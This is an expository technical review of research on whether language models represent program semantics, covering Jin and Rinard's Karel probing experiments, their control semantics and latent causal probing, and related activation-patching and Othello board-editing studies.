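The smallest probe is linear and needs 4,100 parameters to choose among four headings on one grid. The other two are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). The one-layer MLP has an intermediate stage with 256 outputs, and the two-layer MLP adds another with 1,024. Each stage also applies batch normalization, which rescales its weighted sums using their average and spread within the batch. The weighted sums in these stages take about 262,000 parameters in the one-layer MLP and 526,000 in the two-layer MLP, so the larger probes could do a good deal of calculation of their own.

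Jin and Rinard train the probes on the first 100,000 traces from the training specifications, adjusting the settings until the scores nearly stop improving. They then measure accuracy on traces from the test specifications.

They combine the results into a single score, semantic content, which is the geometric mean of the probe's accuracy on the three features:

$$\text{semantic content} = \sqrt[3]{a_{\text{heading}} \times a_{\text{position}} \times a_{\text{obstacle}}}.$$

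For states after a program's first command, the two-layer MLP identified the heading in 89.1 percent of cases, the position in 93.3 percent and the presence of an obstacle in 79.5 percent. The geometric mean of these accuracies is about 87.1 percent, and their ordinary average is 87.3. The linear probe scored 46.7, 85.0 and 73.7 percent on the same states. Its geometric mean is 66.4 percent and its ordinary average is 68.5, a larger difference because its accuracy on heading is much lower than on the other two features.

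Semantic content differs from the share of states that a probe gets entirely right. In the first case, the error rates are 10.9, 6.7 and 20.5 percent. The probe therefore gets all three answers right for 61.9 percent of states if the errors never coincide, and for 79.5 percent if they coincide as often as possible. Both figures are below the semantic content of 87.1.

### What the probes recovered

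The last column in the table below gives the finished model's semantic content for current states at all points in its programs. The other columns cover only the states after the first command, and the geometric means are calculated from the three accuracies.

| Probe | Heading | Position | Obstacle | Semantic content, first command | Semantic content, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.7 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
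| One-layer MLP | 76.7 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Two-layer MLP | 89.1 | 93.3 | 79.5 | 87.1 | 82.3 |

The scores are lower over all states because position becomes harder to read as a program goes on. The two-layer MLP identified the position in 93.3 percent of cases after one command, but only 62.9 percent after eight. Jin and Rinard point out that step-by-step execution would produce this decline, since an early mistake carries over into later states. There are also more possible positions after eight commands, which would make the classification harder even if the model's record of the position were perfect.

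The separate accuracies are not equally impressive. Random guessing among four headings is right 25 percent of the time, so 89.1 percent for heading is a large gain. In a program of randomly drawn commands, however, four out of five first commands cannot move the robot, and a probe that always answered "still at the start" would be right at least 80 percent of the time. The model's own programs are more compact than random ones and may contain a larger share of moves, but the linear probe's 85.0 percent for position is still not strong evidence by itself. The same caution applies to obstacles, because a probe that always answered "no" would be right whenever the way is clear. Obstacle scores also barely depend on the probe, with less than six points between the smallest and the largest.

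Heading accounts for most of the gap between the probes. The linear probe got the heading right only 46.7 percent of the time. Three of the five commands don't change the heading, so on random one-command programs, repeating the starting heading would be right about 60 percent of the time. The linear probe therefore did not reliably recover even the starting heading.

One possible explanation is that the model's hidden state encodes the current heading and the coming command separately, and the larger probes combine them to compute the new heading. A left turn changes east to north but north to west, so the effect of the command depends on the old heading. Weighted sums of the two separate encodings cannot give the correct new heading in every case, but an MLP can. The measured scores are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

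The simplest probe scores a modest 63.2. The higher scores, 79.1 and 82.3, come from probes that might be executing part of the program themselves. Jin and Rinard use their alternative semantics to measure how much of the execution the probes do.

### States that lie ahead

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict program states further ahead from the same hidden state $h_i$. These probes predict either $s_{i+1}$, one step after the current state, or $s_{i+2}$, two steps after it. Since $h_i$ comes before $t_i$, $s_{i+2}$ depends on three commands that are not yet in the text. Greedy decoding again makes the task well defined, because the same specification always leads to the same program.

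A probe might do well on this task without information about later commands, since one state usually resembles the next. In the example program, from the first `move` onward, using each row of the abstract state as the prediction for the next row gets 11 of 15 entries right. Jin and Rinard therefore compare the probes with a baseline that uses the true current state as its prediction.

This baseline is hard to beat because it starts from the exact current state. The probe has only the hidden state, from which even the two-layer MLP reads the current state imperfectly, with a semantic content of 82.3. If that probe simply reused its reading of the current state as its prediction, it would make nearly all the baseline's mistakes and add its own. To beat the baseline, it has to predict changes well enough to make up for its errors about the current state.

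Only the two-layer MLP beat the baseline, scoring 77.3 against 75.6 for states two steps ahead. The linear probe and the one-layer MLP fell short of it at two steps, and all three probes did at one step. The pattern makes sense, since copying becomes less accurate as the robot has more time to turn and move. But the margin is only 1.7 points, and only the probe with the most capacity achieved it.

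The 2023 version had a more favorable result. Jin and Rinard used a linear probe for the heading and calculated the highest accuracy that any rule could reach by predicting the future heading from the true current one. This limit was 62.2 percent for one step ahead and 40.7 percent for two. When a probe read the current heading correctly, the probe for the future heading was right 68.4 percent of the time at one step and 61.0 percent at two. The margin is much larger at two steps, but the comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the cases where the current heading was read correctly may be easier ones.

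These results support a limited claim about planning. The hidden state contains some information about program states that depend on commands still to come. In the 2023 version, Jin and Rinard compare this to a common account of human speech, in which a speaker forms a message before putting it into words. The comparison suggests that the model settles on a course of action before writing it out.

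A simpler explanation is possible, because the model's input includes the output grids, which show the robot's final position and direction. Near the end of a program, the state two steps ahead is the final state, so a probe could predict it from a copy of the output, without any record of the commands that lead there. This would have been common in the 2023 experiment, where the model's programs averaged only 1.6 commands. It is less common with the longer programs of 2024, but it could still account for a margin of 1.7 points. In another test, Jin and Rinard blanked out the output grids and the scores for future states dropped sharply, although they also forced the model to follow other programs.

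The two explanations can both be partly right, because information about the goal is useful for choosing commands. A model that encodes the final heading has part of what it needs to plan. To show that it has a plan in a stronger sense, an experiment would have to show that the model encodes the intermediate states of a particular route to the goal while several routes are still possible, and that changing those encoded states changes the commands that follow.

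### Following a program that the model did not choose

A further comparison tests whether the hidden states fit the model's own choices in particular. Jin and Rinard repeated the recording procedure, but at each step they replaced the most probable token with the corresponding command from the reference program:

$$t_i = \text{the } i\text{th command of the reference program}.$$

The model still processes the text and computes $h_i$, but the command it gave the highest probability may not be what comes next. There was reason to expect higher scores from this procedure, because training had raised the probability of reference programs, not of the model's own output. The hidden states might therefore have matched the reference programs best.

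For most of training, the linear probe read both past and future states more easily from reference programs than when the model followed its own most probable commands. By the end, all the probes had higher semantic content when the model followed its own commands, and the gap was particularly large for current and future states.

Much of that gap is unavoidable. Many programs usually fit the same specification, and the reference program is a random one of them. If the model gives `move` the highest probability and the reference program continues with `turnLeft`, the hidden state may accurately reflect the state after `move`, but the probe's answer still counts as wrong. Even a perfect model could not predict which of several equally suitable commands comes next. The same uncertainty affects the "current" state, which also depends on a command the model has not yet received.

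The scores for current and future states are higher when the label matches the command the model is about to produce. This is consistent with the hidden state encoding the effects of that command as well as the state reached so far. In Jin and Rinard's interpretation, a forced command may lead to a program state that the model's hidden state did not already encode.

Past states are a cleaner comparison, because the commands that produced them are already in the text under both procedures. The probes were again more accurate on the model's own programs, though by a smaller margin. Part of this difference may come from length, since the model tends to write shorter programs than the reference ones and the probes are more accurate near the start of a program. Jin and Rinard call the test preliminary and leave open how other ways of choosing tokens, such as sampling them according to their probabilities,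 would affect the match between hidden states and program states.

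## Separating what the model represents from what the probe learns

Jin and Rinard trained the probes in the Karel experiment on labels from which a capable probe could learn the semantics of the language, for example that `turnLeft` changes north to west and that `move` has no effect in front of an obstacle. According to the syntactic record hypothesis, the probes learned to execute programs from these labels, while the language model only stored a copy of its input.

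### Control tasks and random labels

Researchers who probe for grammar met the same problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model with no post-training. They then gave the same kinds of probe a nonsense task. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 labels at random and kept it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might get label 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them afterwards. A probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

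$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe predicted 97.2 percent of the parts of speech and 71.2 percent of the random labels correctly, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. An MLP probe with one layer of 1,000 hidden units did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3 percent, but it also predicted 92.8 percent of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced part-of-speech accuracy. Hewitt and Liang concluded that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units have more capacity than they need. The two Karel MLPs are in that size range.

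Random labels would not help with Karel, however. This kind of control task would assign random features to each program state, so a grid might be labeled "facing east, two squares north" wherever the robot was. Jin and Rinard object that this destroys the way commands combine in a program. A probe that executes programs repeatedly applies a few rules, and no such rules generate random labels, so it would do well on the real task and badly on the control. A probe that only reads off states the model has already computed would score the same way, so high selectivity would not show which kind of probe it was.

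Control tasks also assume that accuracy on random labels measures the probe's own ability to learn, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its probe, which uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, reaches 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, although another test had ranked it as the probe least able to learn a task by itself. Hidden states make it easy to tell which word is present, so a high control score may be partly due to the model.

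Researchers still use random labels when these can test for the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when patched into a model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control gives all states at one position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. For Karel, the shortcut is that the probe could execute a stored program itself, so the control has to be something the probe could execute equally well.

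### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They call it a false dichotomy. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Processing cannot add information, so if $X$ is a text, $H$ the hidden states computed from it and $S$ a property of the text,

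$$I(S; H) \le I(S; X).$$

If no two texts give the same hidden states, the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the property as the text does, whatever the model has learned. A probe that recovered all of this information would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of the model.

In Karel, a lossless record of the grids and commands would allow a perfect probe to score 100 percent. The same would be true for any other language with the same commands but different rules. An experiment can still measure what Pimentel and colleagues call ease of extraction, a term they urge researchers to define more carefully but do not define themselves. One way to measure it is to compare probe scores under two sets of rules, using the same hidden states and probe design.

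### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard make that comparison by reassigning the five commands. The program text and the hidden states stay exactly as they were. Only the labels change, because a different interpreter now executes the program. They define two alternative semantics, which they call flip and adversarial:

| Command in the text | Original effect | Effect under flip | Effect under adversarial |
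|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |
| `putMarker` | put marker | put marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick marker | pick marker | turn right |

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state at step $i$, $t_i$ the command the model writes and $s_i$ the real program state after it. The alternative trace starts from the same grids and follows the same commands:

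$$s'_0 = s_0, \qquad s'_i = \mathrm{exec}_{\text{alt}}(t_i, s'_{i-1}).$$

Two probes of the same design then learn from the same hidden states:

$$\mathrm{probe}_{\text{orig}}: h_i \mapsto s_i, \qquad \mathrm{probe}_{\text{alt}}: h_i \mapsto s'_i.$$

For example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north on a grid without obstacles, and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`, `move`. The table gives the robot's offset (squares east, squares north) and heading after each command.

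| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) north | (0, 0) north | (0, 0) north |
| `turnRight` | (0, 0) east | (0, 0) west | (0, 1) north |
| `move` | (1, 0) east | (−1, 0) west | (0, 1) west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0) north | (−1, 0) north | (0, 1) north |
| `move` | (1, 1) north | (−1, 1) north | (0, 1) west |

A record of the four commands and the starting grid is equally useful for predicting all three columns, so the syntactic record hypothesis implies similar scores. If the hidden state instead encodes "one square east, one square north, facing north", the alternative probe has to infer its target from a state computed under different semantics, and its score should be lower.

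Jin and Rinard set two conditions for a fair control. The alternative semantics must reassign the kinds of effect that commands already have, so it can't include a command that makes the robot jump three squares diagonally. It must also combine commands in the same way, so the program still runs from left to right and each command acts on the result of the previous one.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) makes a related change to test behavior, giving language models altered rules to follow while keeping the programs identical. But the Karel model never receives the altered rules. They appear only in the probe's labels, so the comparison can isolate the probe's contribution.

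### The scores

For current states in the finished model, semantic content was highest under the original semantics for all three probes. Jin and Rinard calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial | Gap to flip | Gap to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

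The original semantics also scored higher for the two previous states and the two following ones. Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis because of these gaps and their growth during training. They tested the growth for statistical significance using the second half of training. For current states, the gap between original and flip had a significant positive correlation with the model's generative accuracy for every probe. The correlation for the gap between original and adversarial was also positive and significant for the linear probe and the one-layer MLP, but it was not significant for the two-layer MLP (p = 0.169). All the measurements come from one training run, so they do not show how much the gaps would vary between models trained from different random parameters.

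If the hidden state encodes the real program state, a flip probe can read that state and reflect it, so much of the probe's score depends on what the model computed. The 1.7-point gap therefore doesn't mean that the model contributed 1.7 points and the probe the other 80.6. A small gap is possible under either explanation, but any gap is hard to explain under the syntactic record hypothesis.

The adversarial scores show how much a large probe can compute on its own. For the state one step back, where the text already contains every command involved, the two-layer MLP scored 85.6 under the original semantics and 82.5 under the adversarial semantics. Nothing in its training required the model to compute adversarial states. A probe also can't derive them from the real states alone, because putting down a marker leaves the robot's position and heading unchanged under the original semantics but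 turns it left under the adversarial semantics. Probably the hidden states preserve a good record of the commands and the two-layer MLP can execute much of it. Jin and Rinard do not draw this conclusion, but it is compatible with theirs, because a hidden state can contain both a record of the program and a representation of its effects.

### How well the controls match the original task

A lower score under alternative semantics counts against the syntactic record hypothesis only if the alternative task is no harder for a probe that executes programs. Flip nearly meets this condition. On random grids, left and right are interchangeable, and a random program is as likely to turn one way as the other, so flipped states of random programs should be exactly as hard to calculate as real ones. The match is less exact for programs written by the model, because they fit the obstacles under the real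 rules and the mirrored robot may run into obstacles that the real one avoids.

Flip is also so similar to the original that a good probe might easily convert one into the other. Let $r$ be the number of right turns minus the number of left turns so far, and measure headings in clockwise quarter turns from the starting heading. The real heading is $r$ and the flipped heading is $-r$, both modulo 4, so they are the same after an even number of turns and opposite after an odd number. In random programs, the two headings agree 60 percent of the time after one command, 52 percent after two and close to 50 percent from then on.

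To convert a real heading into a flipped one, a probe has to keep it if it lies on the same axis as the starting heading and reverse it otherwise. An MLP can learn this rule, but a linear probe cannot if the hidden state encodes the two headings separately, just as it cannot compute the sign of a product from the signs of two numbers. That would account for the linear probe's larger flip gap, 5.9 points against 2.3 and 1.7 for the two MLPs. This explanation is inferred from the rules. Jin and Rinard did not test it directly, though they point out that flip usually just mirrors the robot's path.

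The adversarial semantics is harder to convert, and it may also be harder for the probe to learn in its own right. Under the original rules, two of the five commands turn the robot, one moves it, and the two marker commands leave its heading and position unchanged. Under the adversarial rules, four commands turn it and one moves it. Jin and Rinard themselves point out in *Latent Causal Probing* that, because the marker commands now change the abstract state, the drop in score could come from a harder task rather than from what the model represents. A sign of this appeared early in training, when the model wrote repetitive programs and the gap between the original and adversarial scores was noisy and often negative. Jin and Rinard attribute this to some sets of programs being easier under one semantics than the other.

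The outputs in the prompt also complicate the comparison because they come from the original semantics. After the last command of a correct program, the real state is the output grid, which is already in the text, but nothing in the text shows where the flipped or adversarial robot ends up. A hidden state that merely stored the prompt and the commands would therefore favor the original probe, at least near the end of a program. Jin and Rinard also make this criticism in *Latent Causal Probing*, where they write that the initial and final grids given to the model together reveal information about the original rules. A linear probe could copy a heading from the output but could not mirror it, so stored outputs would also produce the largest flip gap in the linear probe. The main experiment can't distinguish stored outputs from a computed program state.

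### Removing the outputs

In another experiment, Jin and Rinard replaced every output in the specification with an empty grid. The specification then no longer showed what the program should do, so they fed the model the reference program one command at a time and recorded its hidden states as before. If the model interprets commands as it receives them, it should not need the outputs, because executing a program requires only the input and the commands.

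The best comparison uses the state one step back, which depends only on commands already in the text. "Blank" marks the experiment without outputs.

| Probe | Original | Original, blank | Gap to flip | Gap to flip, blank | Gap to adversarial | Gap to adversarial, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 60.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 83.6 | 79.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
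| Two-layer MLP | 85.6 | 82.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The probes still decoded the real states nearly as well as before, but they now decoded the mirrored states equally well. For the current state, which depends on a command the model has not received, the flip gaps were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The adversarial gaps remained for every probe and every state tested.

Jin and Rinard offer two explanations for the small flip gaps. First, no training example contained blank outputs, so this setting is far outside the training distribution and the hidden states were not guaranteed to be coherent. Second, they consider flip a very demanding baseline because a probe can often infer its states by reflecting the original ones. They rely instead on the adversarial gaps, which grew with generative accuracy during training, and on the linear probe, whose tiny flip gap also grew.

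Both replies have some force, but neither restores the evidence from flip. The reflection argument works best for MLPs. A linear probe should struggle to reflect a heading, yet its gap fell from 4.5 points to 0.7. This suggests that the outputs caused a good part of the original flip gap, but the experiment also replaced the model's own programs with random ones, and either change could have reduced the gap. The adversarial gaps are still confounded by unequal difficulty. The case against the syntactic record hypothesis therefore rests on flip, a well-matched control whose gap may come from the outputs, and adversarial, a poorly matched control with a large gap.

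### Whether the model recalls states from training

Even if the hidden states contain more than a syntactic record, the model might not have computed the additional information. Under the retrieval hypothesis, it retrieves program states that appeared in its training data. Jin and Rinard give the example of a test program `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`. If a training example contained the shorter program `turnRight`, `move`, that program's output would have shown the state after the second command, and the model could retrieve that state without executing anything.

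Jin and Rinard guarded against retrieval from the training data by leaving out short programs. Every training program has at least six commands, so the model has no example showing the result of a program with one to five commands to recall. The probes still read these early states well. At each of the first five steps, the two-layer MLP's accuracy was between 86.8 and 89.1 percent on heading and between 78.2 and 80.4 percent on obstacles. Jin and Rinard conclude that retrieval cannot account for all the semantic content.

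They did find signs of some retrieval. At the sixth command, the first point at which recall becomes possible, the probes got better at reading the heading:

| Probe | Heading after 5 commands | After 6 | After 7 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 51.5 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 51.7 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| Two-layer MLP | 87.1 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 75.0 |

Heading is the easiest feature to recall because it depends only on the starting heading and the commands. Position also depends on the obstacles, and it showed no comparable jump. The linear probe gained most at the sixth command. Jin and Rinard take this to suggest that the model stores recalled headings in a simple form, while the larger probes can also use the states the model infers.

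The size of the training corpus fits this account. If the five program lengths were equally common, the corpus had about 100,000 six-command programs, enough to include nearly all of the 15,625 possibilities. By the same calculation, it included about 72 percent of the possible seven-command programs and 23 percent of the eight-command ones. The heading scores fall sharply at eight commands, though the difficulty of executing longer programs without a mistake may also contribute to that drop. This calculation is an inference, not a result from the paper. Stored outputs could also have contributed to the jump if many of the model's programs ended at about the sixth command.

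If the probes relied on recalled states, their advantage under the original semantics (the flip gap) should grow from the sixth command onwards, since the model could recall only real states. Instead, it rose from near zero at the first command until the fifth and then shrank. In the experiment with blank outputs, the linear probe's flip gap for heading followed much the same course, from −0.5 points after one command to 3.1 after five and 1.0 after nine. The 3.1-point peak, which is hidden in the average over all depths and features, came at a depth that no training output showed. It is some evidence that the model computes headings under the real rules even without outputs.

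In the same breakdown, most of the adversarial gap was in the heading, where it rose from 9.3 points after one command to 25.4 after two, then fell to 4.3 by the ninth. The position gap stayed between 3.5 and 5.8 points from the second command to the ninth, and the obstacle gap was close to zero at most depths. Heading is the feature that the extra turns affect most directly. For random programs, the best guess from the starting heading alone is right 60 percent of the time after one command under the original rules and 40 percent under the adversarial ones. After two commands, the figures are 44 and 36 percent. The difference in guessing accuracy therefore shrinks from 20 points to 8 while the measured heading gap grows, so guessing alone does not explain the gap at the second command, although a probe that counts turns would still have twice as many to count under the adversarial rules.

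### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard built a better-matched control in *Latent Causal Probing*, their follow-up to the first version of the Karel study. They trained the same kind of model, again only on next-token prediction, and it reached 92.4 percent generative accuracy. They also replaced the informal argument about records and rules with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

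The first part of the graph describes how a training example is generated. The initial grid and the commands have no causes within the graph. Each command and the state before it together cause the next state, and the last state is the output. The text contains the initial grid, the commands and the output, but the states in between are latent.

The graph then continues through the experiment to the probe's accuracy. The rules of the language can affect that accuracy along three paths:

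- The rules shape the training text, which shapes the model's parameters and so its hidden states.
- The rules determine the labels from which the probe learns.
- The rules determine the labels against which the researchers score the probe.

A probe's raw accuracy combines the effects of all three paths, but only the path through the training text is evidence about the model. To isolate one path, Jin and Rinard borrow a measure called the necessary indirect effect. In their example, rain makes employees bring umbrellas, partly because they see it and partly because they hear the forecast. Suppose that 80 percent bring one on a rainy day, but only 30 percent would if the weather station announced sunshine despite the rain. The indirect effect through the forecast is then 50 percentage points.

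In the probing experiment, the model's training plays the part of the forecast. Let $\mathrm{acc}(A, B)$ be the accuracy when the model learns from text produced by rules $A$ and the probe learns and is scored on states produced by rules $B$. With $M$ for the real rules and $M'$ for alternative ones, the contribution of the model's training is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M).$$

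The second term requires a new language model trained on text from the alternative language, which would be prohibitively expensive for large models. Training a new probe is cheap, and it gives $\mathrm{acc}(M, M')$. Jin and Rinard show that this is an acceptable substitute if

$$\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M, M) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M).$$

Put simply, the alternative states must be at least as easy to read as the real ones, both when the model has learned the matching language and when it has learned the other one. From the second condition it follows that

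$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M') \le \mathrm{NIE}.$$

The measured gap is thus a lower bound on what the model's training contributes. The first condition gives the same bound for the reverse experiment, in which a model learns $M'$ and the real rules serve as the alternative. Without these conditions, a gap could reflect a difference in difficulty between the two semantics, as it could with the adversarial semantics.

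The new alternative makes `turnRight` turn left, `turnLeft` move and `move` turn right. The marker commands keep their meaning, so random programs have the same mix of turns and moves under both sets of rules. Jin and Rinard argue that the two conditions hold because the languages differ only in which command names which action, and neither assignment is easier for a language model to learn. They also generate the test programs at random and put a copy of the initial grid where the output should be, so the text no longer contains any information about the real rules.

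They score two groups of states separately. States after six to ten commands are "bound", because the training outputs show the results of programs of those lengths. States after one to five or eleven to fifteen commands are "free", because the training text doesn't settle what they must be. In principle, the commands could do something strange in the middle of a program that later commands always undo, and the training text would look the same. (The paper gives the length of the training programs as six to ten commands in one place and five to nine in another. The grouping fits the first.) A model that represents the free states correctly has extended the rules beyond what its data strictly implies. The division is approximate because it assumes that a million examples covered every combination of grid and program, when there are more than nine million ten-command programs alone.

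| States used to train and score the probe | Accuracy, one-layer MLP | Accuracy, two-layer MLP | Gap, one-layer MLP | Gap, two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | about 48 | about 51 | about 12 | about 15 |
| Free | about 52 | about 58 | about 4 | about 7 |

All the gaps were positive by the end of training, including those of the linear probe, which were generally the smallest. They were also positive when Jin and Rinard trained the probe on bound states and tested it on free ones, or the reverse, and when they used the probe settings from the earlier study. The probes were more accurate on free states than on bound states, but the gap was smaller, so a probe's raw accuracy can be a poor guide to how much the model has contributed.

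These results are the best evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis in its strict form, because the control removes both the unequal difficulty and the outputs. However, the gaps are modest, and a model could produce them without executing whole programs. Suppose that a model only stored its input and kept a running count of right turns minus left turns. The real heading would be easy to read from that count, but the alternative heading, which depends on different commands, would not. The gap would be positive even if the model never tracked the robot's position. The count would still be part of Karel's semantics, and the model could learn it only from the grids, since the commands are interchangeable in randomly generated program text.

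Jin and Rinard also tried two simpler alternatives. Exchanging `move` and `turnLeft` gave almost the same gaps as before. Exchanging `turnRight` and `turnLeft`, the equivalent of flip, gave gaps that were essentially noise around zero. They attribute the near-zero gaps to the similarity of the mirrored labels and point out that one positive result from a valid control is enough, since each gap is only a lower bound. The logic is sound, but when the outputs are missing, the gaps show only that the model's hidden states reflect the difference between turning and moving, and not, on average, which way the robot turns.

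The model must still distinguish left from right when it writes programs. Swapping left and right turns in a correct program with an odd number of turns leaves the robot facing the opposite way, so a model that confused them could not satisfy 92.4 percent of unseen specifications. The model is given the outputs during that task, and it may choose the direction of a turn by comparing the grids. If so, it would have less need to keep track of the direction when the outputs are absent.

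## Whether a model uses the states that a probe can read

A probe can show that a hidden state contains some piece of information, but not that the rest of the model does anything with it. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the model computed the score of `move` as the next command like this:

$$\text{score}(\texttt{move}) = 3h_1 + 0h_2.$$

If $h_2$ were +1 whenever the robot faced north and −1 otherwise, a linear probe could always detect whether the robot faced north. But the score for `move` would not depend on $h_2$, and if the other commands' scores didn't either, $h_2$ would have no effect on the program. A real model has millions of weights between a hidden state and the output, so nobody can find the unused information by inspection.

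Networks preserve a good deal of information about their input even before training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, probed an Othello model with random parameters. Two-layer probes identified the contents of about 74 percent of the squares, compared with 53 percent for always answering "empty". The untrained model's top prediction was an illegal move 93 percent of the time, so it was not using that information to play.

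### Changing a hidden state and predicting the result

A causal intervention tests whether changing a hidden state changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), a study of how models follow permutations, uses a form called activation patching, which copies some of the hidden states from the model's run on one input into its run on another.

Suppose the first program is again `x := 2`, `y := 5`, `x := x + y`, and the hypothesis is that one particular vector after the second line stores the value of `x`. The second program starts with `x := 4`, `y := 1` and is otherwise the same. After copying that vector from the second run into the first, the researcher looks at the model's final answer:

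| Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 7 | the model did not get `x` from this vector |
| 9 | the model got `x` = 4 from the vector and `y` = 5 from elsewhere |
| 5 | the vector supplied both `x` and `y` |

This is an interchange intervention. The hypothesis takes the form of a small program $C$ with a variable $v$, and the researcher makes the same swap in $C$ and in the language model. For a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a hidden vector $h$, the hypothesis predicts

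$$\mathrm{LM}_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = C_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b).$$

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes interchange interventions as the standard tool for studying how language models link names to values. It scores a hypothesis by how closely its predictions match a model's behavior under these interventions across a whole dataset.

The choice of source input matters because an intervention can change the output through something other than the state being tested. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the researchers copied a vector from a problem that adds 10 and doubles into one that adds 100 and doubles. This mainly made the source problem's final answer more likely. The vector may therefore have already contained that answer, in which case the result is little evidence about whether the model uses the intermediate value.

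Researchers can also delete information instead of replacing it, which is called ablation. If performance collapses, and deleting a random part of the same size does much less damage, the model needed something in what they removed. The comparison is necessary because any deletion may disrupt the model. If performance doesn't change, the model may not have used the information, or may have had a second copy elsewhere.

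### The test that the Karel study did not run

Jin and Rinard did not perform this kind of test on the Karel model. Their "semantic probing interventions" are the experiments with alternative semantics, which change only the probe's labels. In the 2024 MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it "an intriguing open question" whether the model uses its internal version of the grid world to solve the navigation problem. He says the results are consistent with the model doing so, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer" the question.

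In one such test, the robot would start facing north and need to end one square to the east, facing east. After the model writes `turnRight`, the next command should be `move`. If a researcher then edited the hidden state to encode "north" again, a model that relied on the encoded heading should write a second `turnRight` instead.

The published probes would not be enough to carry this out. They read an average over the layers, so they do not show which layer to edit. The input grid and the earlier commands would also remain in the text, so later layers could use them to recompute the correct heading and undo the edit.

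### Editing the board in an Othello model

Researchers had already solved similar problems for Othello. A list of Othello moves resembles a program without loops, because each move changes the board according to fixed rules. The player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They trained it only on next-token prediction, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and did no post-training. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. Their two-layer probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer.

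To edit the board, they used the probe in reverse, keeping it fixed and adjusting the hidden state $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ in which one disc had changed color. Each adjustment was

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's reading $p(x)$ and the desired board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They started at the fourth layer and repeated the edit in every later one, because information from before the edit would otherwise flow back in.

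Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed $N$ moves, Li and colleagues took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Scored against the edited board, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors, and editing the hidden states reduced this to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorized the legal moves for those whole boards, though it might have learned rules for parts of a board.

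Gradient descent can alter a vector in many ways, and some of the changes might affect the moves without involving the board state. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, addressed this concern with a much simpler edit to the same model. Their linear probe has a direction for each square and each of the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and a similar edit that erased a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. A single fixed direction probably would not work so well unless the model read the board from it.

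The board state did not explain all of the model's predictions, however. From about move 30, in the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This happened even when they required only 90 percent of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Editing the model's board state still worked in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

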